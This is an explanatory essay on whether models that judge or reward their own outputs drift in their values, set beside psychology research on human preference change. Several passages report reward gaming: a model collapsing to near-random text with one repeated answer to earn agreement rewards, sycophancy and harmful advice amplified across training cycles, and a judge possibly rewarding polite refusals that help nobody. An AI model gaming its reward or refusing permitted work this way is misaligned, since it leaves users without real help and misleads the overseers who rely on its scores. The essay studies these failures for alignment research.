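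In *Puria's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) argues that rewarding an action also strengthens whichever motive produced it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. If a model gives honest advice because it expects honesty to score well, a judge that approves the advice strengthens the model's wish to score well. Puria presents this mostly as a restatement of other people's ideas, and adds that researchers can't yet tell in advance which motive an intervention will reinforce. People also struggle to tell which motive lies behind a good deed, but praising a selfish donor doesn't usually change his motives as directly as a training update can change a model's.

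### An illustration of a frozen and a moving judge

A simple made-up calculation shows why it matters whether the judge moves. Let p measure how cautious a model's answers are, and let q be the level of caution the judge considers right. Training moves the conduct towards the judge's standard, but it overshoots by a constant bias e, perhaps because the judge slightly prefers answers with an extra warning. Each round also moves the standard towards the conduct, because they share weights:

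p(new) = p + a(q + e − p)

q(new) = q + b(p − q)

Take a = 0.3 and e = 0.1, and start with p = 0 and q = 1. A frozen judge has b = 0, and the moving judge in this example has b = 0.1.

| Rounds | Conduct, frozen judge | Conduct, moving judge | Standard, moving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 8.31 | 8.23 |

With the frozen judge, the answers end up slightly too cautious and stay there. With the moving judge, the standard falls at first because the judge is adjusting to answers that are not cautious enough. Once the answers become more cautious than the standard, the same adjustment raises it. The gap between them settles at ae/(a + b) = 0.075, and both then rise by b times that gap, or 0.0075, every round.

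The judge can detect only the gap between the model's answers and the judge's current standard. That gap is smaller than the 0.1 that remains with a frozen judge, so by this measure the drifting model looks better behaved. After 1,000 rounds, its answers are more than eight times as cautious as the original judge's standard called for, but the current judge still rates them as only slightly too cautious.

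Removing the bias stops the drift but doesn't restore the original standard. If e = 0, conduct and standard meet at

(bp + aq)/(a + b)

where p and q are the starting values. This gives 0.75, so the model ends up in perfect agreement with itself at three-quarters of the caution it set out to reach.

A weak outside influence makes a large difference. Suppose that in every round some human-labelled data also move the standard one percent of the way back to 1. The standard then settles at 2 and the conduct at 2.1, which is still too cautious but doesn't keep getting worse as training continues. The partly external feedback in Chu and colleagues' method is an influence of this kind.

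Real models don't follow two straight-line equations, and nobody has measured a and b for moral standards. The drift might be too small to matter, or it might stop once the answers become odd enough for the judge to detect. Still, the calculation shows that agreement between a model's conduct and its current judgment is poor evidence that either is where it should be.

### Self-confirming rewards

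On tasks with right answers, researchers can detect errors that the judge can't. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from their own majority vote, as some of Yang and colleagues' models did. The voting rule never changes, but the votes come from the model being trained, so every update affects the next round's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, giving 41 six times, 42 three times and 43 once, and the correct answer is 42. The majority rule gives 1 to all six answers of 41 and 0 to the rest, including the three right ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. A softer rule rewards each answer according to how common it is, giving 0.6 for 41, 0.3 for 42 and 0.1 for 43. The average error falls from 0.9 to 0.58, but 41 still gets the highest reward. If 41 had been correct, the majority rule would have made no errors.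 Confidence therefore makes the rewards more accurate when the model is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

Tan and colleagues measured three properties of such rewards: how far they are on average from the correct rewards, how closely they follow the policy's own opinion, and whether they tend to be too generous or too strict. To separate the effects, they trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with correct rewards that they had corrupted in different ways. More error lowered the accuracy the model could reach, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Rewards that closely followed the policy's opinion amplified its progress when it was right and its mistakes when it was wrong.

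In ordinary self-rewarding runs, the errors built up over time and leaned further toward rewarding answers too highly. Judging answers with a model instead of a vote made the rewards depend less on the policy overall, but the rewards could still closely match the policy's own judgment on answers it got wrong. This is worrying for constitutional training, which also uses a model as judge.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) raises a related concern about rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other. Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, so the model can score higher by answering more consistently without answering better. Similarly, a person can rehearse an opinion until they never hesitate over it without making it any more accurate.

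To remedy this, Tan and colleagues pool the answers of several different models, weight the rewards by how confident the group is, and use disagreement to find confident mistakes. Their approach scored 6.2 percent higher than the best method in which a model rewards itself, and came within 3.6 percent of the score from training on known answers.

### Sixty models that set their own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Ziqian Zhong removed nearly all outside influence on the reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts about AI risk, the model's own feelings and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the program asked the model what reward it wanted to give, from 0 to 9, without suggesting any criteria. In half of the runs, the question also included a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself.

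The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Each run had 600 steps with four prompts per step, or 38,400 answers in total. The reply containing the grade earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so the training didn't directly encourage high grades.

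Zhong ran this 60 times. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Zhong used one wording of the question about the reward in 30 runs and a second wording in the other 30. Otherwise, the runs differed only in the random choices made during training. The 60 models all ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one professed love for the universe, and another became a Party loyalist. One produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to praise its own draft as worth "a full Band 10/10".

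Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and always denied having feelings or being conscious. After training, the models claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and many said they had feelings. But many of them had also started answering yes to almost any question, so those claims aren't strong evidence about feelings. Most of the models' answers were largely consistent across different questions.

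GRPO may explain the spread. If the judge gives all 16 answers a nine, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. What it learns depends on the few answers that happen to get a different grade. The untrained model wasn't a careful judge. When asked to grade its own answers, it named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were nines. Small chance differences in the early grades could therefore push each run in a different direction, and the changed model would then grade the next answers. The judge would change during training, as in the illustration, but it would have had almost no standard to begin with.

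Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the spread comes from the judge changing and how much from the lack of criteria. The model also has only two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a large model judging by a detailed constitution might behave very differently.

Training with an outside judge can also produce varied characters. *What am I, if not an AI?*, another LessWrong post, describes training two models to stop identifying themselves as language models, without telling them what to be instead. A separate model scored the answers, mostly on whether they avoided mentioning being an AI. One model, from the French company Mistral, became a Catholic American woman in most runs. The other, from Meta's Llama family, became a different person each time, though usually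 an outdoorsy, working-class American. The variety evidently depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

Anthropic's persona selection model could explain why a small amount of training might change so much. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a huge range of characters, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. Zhong's training would then have selected among characters the model could already play. People can also pretend to be someone else, but grading their own essays would rarely lead them to take on a new identity such as the Guardian Angel of China.

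### How choices change people's preferences

People adjust their standards to fit their conduct. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and let each woman choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the products again, those who had chosen between two similarly attractive products liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change and have reused his design many times.

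For decades, most researchers studying whether choices change preferences overlooked a statistical problem, which Keith Chen and Jane Risen set out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose someone ranks a set of posters, putting one seventh and another ninth. Rankings like this are imprecise. If she then chooses the ninth over the seventh, she probably already liked it more than her ranking suggested, so she is likely to rank it higher next time even if her taste hasn't changed.

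Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rank all the posters twice before choosing. The gap between the posters they later chose and those they later rejected still widened from the first ranking to the second. A choice can't affect rankings made before it, so at least part of the classic effect was an artefact.

Later researchers designed studies that avoid the problem, for example by comparing the change in preferences after a choice with the change when the choice comes last. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 such studies with about 2,200 participants. They still found the effect, with an average size of 0.40 standard deviations. So choosing does change what people like, although less reliably than the older experiments implied.

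Most of these studies concern posters, snacks or holidays, and moral standards may be harder to change than preferences like these. *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, discusses a more general process. People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them as their own. The landlord may have turned away foreign tenants because his father did. When asked why, he says that their references are hard to check, and from then on he worries about references.

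Cushman argues that rationalization is useful on the whole. Habits and customs can contain information nobody has put into words, and rationalizing gets some of it into a form that people can reason with. Someone who has always avoided a certain mushroom because her family does might decide that it must be poisonous, and she might well be right. He calls the invented reasons a useful fiction, since reasoning didn't cause the action.

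Moving the judge towards the conduct helps only if the conduct contains something that the judgment lacks. The family's mushroom habit probably does, but the landlord's father may have passed on nothing except prejudice. For language models, Young hypothesizes that the useful knowledge is mostly in the judgments and that conduct leaves it unused. If that's right, moving the judge would usually lose information. In the illustration without bias, this loss lowered the standard from 1 to 0.75.

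We can't compare the sizes of these effects directly, because a change of 0.40 standard deviations in ratings of posters has no common unit with a change in a model's name and its claims about having feelings. But the effects differ in scope. In the human studies, a choice changes how much people like the two things they chose between, but not most of their other tastes. Training can also change a model's answers to questions that weren't part of the choice, because all its answers depend on the same weights.

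Speed is also hard to compare. A person can change their mind within minutes of a single choice, while a single gradient step usually changes a model much less. Training makes up for this with repetition, since a model can grade its own conduct 38,400 times without interruption, which few people do.

A person also keeps more evidence that could contradict the new standard. The woman with the chicken may decide, after years of eating it, that birds feel very little. But she still winces when she sees one hurt, her old diary contains her doubts, and her friends remember what she used to say. A model in a closed training loop has no such evidence unless the developers supply it. Its pretraining text contains accounts of suffering chickens, but the updates that change its standard can also change how it responds to those accounts.

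Developers can store a model's original weights and have that exact version judge the latest answers, whereas nobody can ask the landlord as he was at twenty what he thinks of the bank rule. The comparison also avoids much of Chen and Risen's problem, because researchers can question the original model repeatedly and average out the noise. The original model may be wrong too, but a large disagreement would at least show that something had changed.

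### Endorsement by a judge trained on what it endorses

A model trained on a constitution will probably approve of it. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts how Claude models began describing a "soul document" in late 2025, before Anthropic had announced that it existed. A researcher extracted long passages of it from a model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models to follow the document. If someone had asked one of those models whether the document was good, its training on the document would have partly shaped its answer.

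Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it. The company says it therefore doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also says that it wants to know where Claude disagrees, and that its decisions could change as a result.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why agreement and disagreement deserve different treatment. Suppose a model trained on a good constitution would endorse it 95 percent of the time, and one trained on a flawed constitution would endorse that 90 percent of the time. Somebody who starts out thinking that the constitution is equally likely to be good or flawed, and then learns that the model endorses it, should raise the probability that it is good from 50 to only about 51 percent:

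0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

If the model rejects the constitution, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33 percent. Approval is less informative the more reliably training produces it, but an objection that survives the training can still be informative. The objection might also be noise or a flaw in the model, so someone has to examine the reasons for it.

In Zhong's runs, each of the 60 models learned from answers that it had graded highly itself. They ended up with very different characters, including one that loved the universe and one that was loyal to the Party. Their approval therefore can't have tracked a single correct view of what a model should be like.

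People's approval of their own upbringing has the same weakness. Part of the reason the landlord thinks his parents raised him well is that they raised him to think so. The constitution makes a similar comparison in saying that everyone's character comes from somewhere. But a belief isn't false just because something influenced it. A child whose parents taught her that stealing is wrong has good reason to keep believing it, even though she would probably have believed almost anything they taught her at that age.

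But an upbringing usually leaves more room for rejection than a training run designed to produce agreement. The landlord's sister grew up in the same house, heard the same remarks about foreigners, and came to think their parents were wrong. Children also leave home, marry people who grew up differently, and find out what it is like to live by their parents' rules. Someone's acceptance of what they were taught is worth more if they had real chances to reject it than if their parents kept them at home and rewarded them for agreeing. The second case is closer to how a model learns its constitution.

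The earlier Claude models that commented on the new document had not trained on its final text, but they had trained on earlier material from the same company, so their opinions were only partly independent. A model from another developer would be less likely to approve just because it was trained to, although it would probably have trained on much of the same internet text. People can also examine the reasons Claude gives for endorsing a principle without giving any weight to the endorsement itself.

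## What many rounds of self-revision do

Each of Zhong's models went through 600 updates in a single training run. An error too small to matter in one update can matter a great deal when repeated that many times. If the woman with the chicken reconsidered her dinner once a month, she would need fifty years to do it 600 times.

The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a single update does so little and because researchers use the word "round" for several processes. The effect of repetition depends heavily on which process is repeated. A model may rewrite an answer several times within a conversation, which doesn't change its weights. Or it may go through rounds of training. Yuan and colleagues ran only two of these, but each used thousands of pairs of answers.

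### How much people's moral judgments move

It is hard to count how often people seriously revise a moral view, but studies that repeat their questions give a rough idea. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), 241 people, almost all British, judged six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

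On average, participants reversed 14 percent of their judgments between the first and second weeks and 12 percent between the second and third, although nobody had tried to change their minds. The rate was 6 percent for the surgeon case and as high as 20 percent for the gas case.

Few of these changes look carefully considered. People who had switched on a dilemma once had more than seven times the odds of switching on it again. Ratings that rose one week also tended to fall the next, with a slope of −0.39 between successive changes. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus random error, the slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high rating is usually followed by a lower one. The slope would be zero if the opinions themselves wandered at random. The measured slope is closer to the value for a fixed opinion. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely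 to change their judgments, which is also hard to explain if people had good reasons for changing them.

Rehren also analysed another team's survey, in which 127 people said how much they agreed with moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Over two and a half years, 13 to 20 percent of the answers switched sides, depending on the kind of statement. That is hardly more than switched in a week, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. Lasting reversals on any one moral question therefore seem rare.

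### What thinking longer does to an attitude

Rehren didn't ask anyone to reflect between sessions. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that when people keep thinking about something, their attitudes toward it tend to become more extreme. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect.

In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) described imaginary people to 64 students, using four or eight adjectives for each person. The students rated how much they liked each person, from −7 to +7. Each student then reread descriptions of people they had moderately liked or disliked. After each description, the student spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge questions, then rated the person again.

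After people had time to think, 52 percent of their ratings became more extreme, compared with 39 percent after the quiz. The difference came entirely from the four-adjective descriptions. Tesser and Cowan suggest that thinking adds details that fit the first impression, and that this is easier when there are few facts to contradict them. An earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser supports this, since people who had time to think about a likeable or unpleasant partner listed more thoughts that matched their first impression. But Tesser and Cowan found no such difference when they had their own students list their thoughts, which they attribute to the way they collected the lists.

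They also cite similar results for political and social issues, and a study in which attitudes were more likely to become extreme the longer people thought. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repeated exposure has a similar effect, because people may silently judge a thing again each time they encounter it.

Later research found limits to the mere thought effect. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports that the effect depends partly on how confident people are in their own thoughts, and can reverse when they have too much time. *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information* (Clarkson, Valente and colleagues, 2013) explored whether a fear of being wrong makes people dwell on thoughts that go against their attitude. According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005), a doctoral dissertation,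 the literature suggests that merely thinking about something makes attitudes more extreme and that analysing one's reasons makes them less so, though this may vary with the person. Motives may also matter, since *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people's attitudes move towards the ones they want to have.

So more reflection doesn't always make people more extreme, and disliking an imaginary stranger is very different from holding a moral conviction. Tesser and Cowan also took their second rating immediately after the 90 seconds. If the woman spends an evening thinking about chicken farms, she may feel more strongly about them that night but be back to her original view a week later, as many of Rehren's participants were.

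### Revising an answer within a conversation

Language models can revise an answer repeatedly without further training. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a model answer, then repeatedly told it to improve the answer. The instructions were general, such as to avoid bias and stereotypes, and didn't point out specific faults. Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

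The answers improved and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model's score peaked in the first round and stayed there.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from a model's internal state. The repeated instructions kept the state on the non-toxic side of the classifier's boundary. The model also became less uncertain about what to write, so its successive answers varied less.

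Liu and colleagues then inserted immoral instructions into rounds 2, 5 and 8. The model's internal state immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. They call the effect of moral instructions irreversible, but this experiment suggests that it lasts only as long as the instructions continue. Levelling off also doesn't show that the final answer is good, since a model can't correct a stereotype it doesn't recognise.

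### Revising a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, so changing it affects more than one answer. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 write their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in test conversations. It could then adopt the draft and begin again, or declare that it had finished. Some runs gave the model no goal, some told it to make itself happier, and others told it to make itself better. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

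The model stopped on its own in 31 of the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped every time, usually after a few revisions, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Most runs had a limit of 20 revisions. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 revisions, and the model still didn't stop.

For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs, and GPT-4o's prompts still contained such values after 100 revisions. Other values appeared and disappeared. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after including it. Sometimes this happened only because the prompt got shorter. One Claude Sonnet prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

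These are stated values, and a model can state a value without acting on it. To see whether the revisions changed behaviour, Stroganov had each model answer the same question under an old prompt and under the one that replaced it. Using the old prompt, the model then judged which answer was better, without being told which prompt had produced each one. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

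For GPT-4o, the verdict flipped in all 20 comparisons, which ranged from the first revision to the 96th. In its notes on the 50th version, GPT-4o described a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse in eight comparisons and better in three. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won seven of ten, but most of those wins came from the first prompt it wrote. None of the models considered in their notes that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

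The GPT-4o comparisons were only between one version and the next, so they can't rule out that a hundred imperceptible changes added up to a noticeable one. Something like that happened to the wording in one of the runs about happiness. The text began with a statement that GPT-4o, as an AI, doesn't feel emotions as humans do. By the tenth version the mention of being an AI was gone, and by the end the text included the line "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy".

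The stable values probably came from the weights. These never changed, so however far a prompt strayed, the same model read it and wrote the next one. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-revision, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers.

### Training on the previous model's answers

That anchor disappears when the weights change. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven traits grow stronger when models train on text from their predecessors: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's share price.

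Roe and colleagues first trained a model on a small set of examples showing one of these traits. That model then replied to people asking for advice about work, health and other everyday problems, and its replies became the training data for the next model. In this supervised training, every new model started from the same original weights, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

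Most traits stayed about the same or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 replies per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they repeated one of the runs where it grew ten times with different random choices, it didn't grow in any of the repeats. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none of those where they also retrained the first model. With more replies per cycle, traits tended to persist without growing, in some runs for at least 20 cycles.

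Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents, which is closer to how AI text on the internet might end up in later pretraining. Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. In one case, a model's harmful tendencies increased with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Amplification tended to ruin the writing, and one superstitiously optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

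Preference training gave a different result. For each prompt, the researchers labelled the newest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse, then trained with DPO. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, superstitious optimism and mystical bliss kept growing under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly remained coherent, but their sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, traits did not grow, except when a large dataset was combined with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that never decreased. Even then, the growth stopped after the second cycle.

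Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Let d be how far the current model has moved from the original on some trait. The training pairs contrast these two models, so suppose each cycle pushes the model k × d further in the same direction. If the weights carry over, the new distance is (1 + k)d, which grows whenever k is positive. If training restarts from the original, the new distance is kd, which grows only when k is above 1. With k = 0.5 and a starting distance of 1, four cycles give about 5.1 if the weights carry over and 0.06 if they don't. Larger datasets and learning rates probably raise k, which would fit the exception. Real traits have a maximum, so the growth can't continue forever.

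Supervised training has no such push, because each new model only copies the last one. An imperfect copy usually has a little less of the trait. With just 30 examples, it can have more by chance, which may be why amplification was so hard to reproduce.

Roe and colleagues used no judge in the preference experiment. They always counted the newest model's answer as the winner, to imitate users who keep preferring the latest version. A judge who disliked the trait would push the other way, so the result doesn't show that self-feedback training must amplify traits. It does suggest that carrying weights forward is riskier than starting again from a pretrained model. Yuan and colleagues carried weights forward for two rounds, whereas Bai and colleagues trained a fresh pretrained model on their revised answers. The experiments were also small, with 12 test questions per trait.

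### When agreement is the reward

Training on a model's own majority vote can improve its answers for hundreds of updates and then make them much worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights this way on mathematics problems. For each update, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. When the model trained on a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 updates, and then fell sharply. By the 600th update it had written about 307,000 answers but hadn't yet seen every problem once.

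After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. This earned full marks, since all 32 answers agreed. The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

Better engineering doesn't seem to solve this. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Nearly every combination of training settings they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combinations lasted only about 1,000 updates.

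The reason is the one in Yang and colleagues' equations, where a model's majority answer keeps gaining probability whether or not it is correct. Let p be that probability, and let β again set the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best policy under that penalty gives the majority answer a probability of

p(new) = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1 and p starts at 0.4, repeating this raises p to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates move p in the same direction, but only part of that distance each time.

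He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases it just became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In two cases its answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong.

The number of different problems also mattered. Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues think that a model learns a few problems as isolated facts but has to change its general behaviour to learn many. This need not conflict with Roe and colleagues' finding that traits sometimes grew with 30 examples and not with 50. Roe and colleagues drew a new sample every cycle, so a small sample could carry a trait further by chance, whereas He and colleagues reused the same few problems.

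Self-judgment held up better in a number game, where the model combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked its own solutions. The checks became less accurate after about 200 updates, as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the solutions kept improving. Unlike moral advice, a sum can be checked easily, and the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

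A judge that scores answers against a constitution doesn't reward agreement for its own sake, so a model wouldn't automatically earn full marks by repeating one answer. But it might still earn them in a similar way, such as by giving a polite refusal that breaks none of the principles and helps nobody. None of these mathematics experiments tested for that.

### A proof that self-rewarding works

Mathematical theory can seem more encouraging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. In the version of self-rewarding it analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so the model learns to favour answers it was already likely to give.

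They measure the starting model with κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. If that probability is 1 percent on every question, κ₀ is 100. Now suppose that training runs for T rounds with n examples each. On some questions the final model will still give its favourite answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such questions is at most

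(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most likely answer to any question. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely answer and the second most likely. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the starting model soon stops mattering.

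But in this proof, a poor model is one that is unsure of its answers. The theorem guarantees that the final model will be confident in its own favourite answer, and this counts as success even if the answer is wrong. He et al. describe the same process, and their results are compatible with the theorem.

Further rounds, however many, can at most halve the bound. Since c covers the starting model as well, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that training can reach the best policy. It doesn't cover a judge that grades answers by written criteria, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

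### Slowness, forgetting and interruption

Repeated revision tends to settle when something fixed keeps pulling it back, such as the unchanged weights in Stroganov's runs or the restarts in Roe and colleagues' experiments. It drifts when each round builds on the last and something keeps pushing the revisions in the same direction, as with the judge in the earlier illustration, whose standard for caution kept rising. Collapse requires an easy way to earn full reward, and a long run gives the model more chances to find one.

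People have several protections against drift and collapse, none of which requires wisdom. One is that they revise their views slowly. Between reconsiderations, the woman eats with friends, reads the news and perhaps visits a farm, so her next thoughts don't depend only on her last ones. In a closed training loop, the model only writes and grades more answers between updates.

Forgetting also helps people discard bad reasoning. Someone who invents an excuse for eating chicken one evening may have forgotten it by the weekend. When a model trains on such an excuse, the gradient update stores its effect in the weights, and the next update builds on it. But people also forget good arguments, and someone who realizes on Monday that eating chicken is wrong may order it again on Friday. Restarting a model from its original weights has the same disadvantage, because it removes improvements along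 with unwanted traits.

Some experimental evidence suggests that interruption can keep opinions from becoming more extreme. When Tesser and Cowan's students had only four adjectives to go on, those who spent the 90 seconds thinking became about half a point more extreme on average, while those who did the quiz moved about a third of a point back towards neutral. Some of the movement towards neutral may have been chance, since the researchers had picked fairly strong ratings to begin with. Still, hunger, boredom and phone calls probably end many lines of thought before they go very far.

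These protections limit how far a person's private thinking can escalate, but they don't correct a view that was wrong from the start. The landlord has thought about his tenants for twenty years, slowly, forgetfully and with frequent interruptions, and he still turns foreigners away.

Developers can imitate some of this by restarting from earlier weights, penalising large changes or ending training early. Yang and colleagues delayed collapse by training two different models together. To end training early, developers need a way to tell when the answers start getting worse. In mathematics, a few dozen problems with known solutions may be enough. For moral advice, developers would probably have to ask people which answers are better.

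## Learning from the consequences of acting

Developers could also judge a model's moral advice by finding out what happened to the people who took it. People often learn about right and wrong from the consequences of their actions. Someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings may discover a month later that the friend would much rather have known the truth. The lie seemed kind beforehand, and thinking about it for longer might not have changed that.

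### Mill's breakdown

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", because we find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. Lee reproduces the passage, from *On Liberty*, in *Experiments in Living*.

Mill's own upbringing was an experiment of this kind, though he hadn't chosen it. His father raised him on the theory of Jeremy Bentham, who held that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about. He realised that he wouldn't, and was depressed for months. He later credited Wordsworth's poetry with part of his recovery.

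Elizabeth Anderson uses this breakdown as evidence against Bentham in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991). As Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, she thinks a theory of the good has to give people a self-understanding that they find compelling and that explains both their crisis and their recovery. Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy. Mill came to believe that some goods are higher than others, not just larger, which better explained how poetry had helped him.

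Mill is only one case, and overwork or a lonely childhood might have made him depressed whatever theory he had learned. People can also be convinced by a false explanation of their troubles. Still, Mill had known the arguments for Bentham's theory since boyhood, and he began to doubt it only when living by it went badly.

Mill recommended such experiments for conduct that mainly concerns the person who tries it, but many moral choices have their worst effects on other people. If the woman with the chicken gives up meat for a month, she will learn how much she misses it, but not what chickens feel. The landlord has been running his experiment for twenty years, but he never saw most of the families again, so he did not see what happened to them afterwards.

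Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, also experimented on other people. He housed, educated and drilled his workers, made a large profit, and declared his principles universal. He judged his theory himself, by results that his workers had to live with. Schliesser notes that Owen shared neither his methods nor his data.

### Values we can't know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't know the value of some experiences until we have had them. Someone without children can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. So she can't decide whether to have children by imagining both lives and choosing the better one.

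Becoming a parent doesn't fully settle the question either. If parenthood changes her values, she may later approve of the choice by values it helped shape, which is the problem of the moving judge again. She can ask other parents, but their answers may not tell her what parenthood would be like for her.

Paul's examples are mostly choices about one's own life, and many moral questions don't depend on knowing what something feels like. The landlord could work out that he is treating foreigners unfairly without being turned away himself, though he might still underestimate how bad it is to spend a winter looking for a home.

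### Regret, guilt and moral learning

People feel regret when they compare what happened with what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They feel guilt when they believe they have wronged someone, and this often leads them to apologise or make amends. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, a 2014 reply to Haidt, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that feelings belong to a learning system that adjusts to experience. If he is right, a quick intuition may reflect a good deal of past learning.

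But guilt can only enforce standards a person already has, and the landlord feels no guilt. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery, because everyone has taught him that it is theft. Travelling with Jim changes what he does, but he still believes he is doing wrong.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, build on work by Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett. In Cushman and Crockett's account, one system learns to like or dislike an action from how it turned out on average in the past, while another predicts what the action would cause this time. Maier and colleagues add that people also learn which way of deciding to trust. In one of their models, someone who has just seen the result of a decision updates the value Q of the strategy behind it:

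Q(new) = Q(old) + α(m − Q(old))

Here m is how right the decision now seems to the person, and α is how fast they learn. If someone values rule-following at 0.5, follows a rule, and then rates the decision 0.9, an α of 0.2 raises the value to 0.58.

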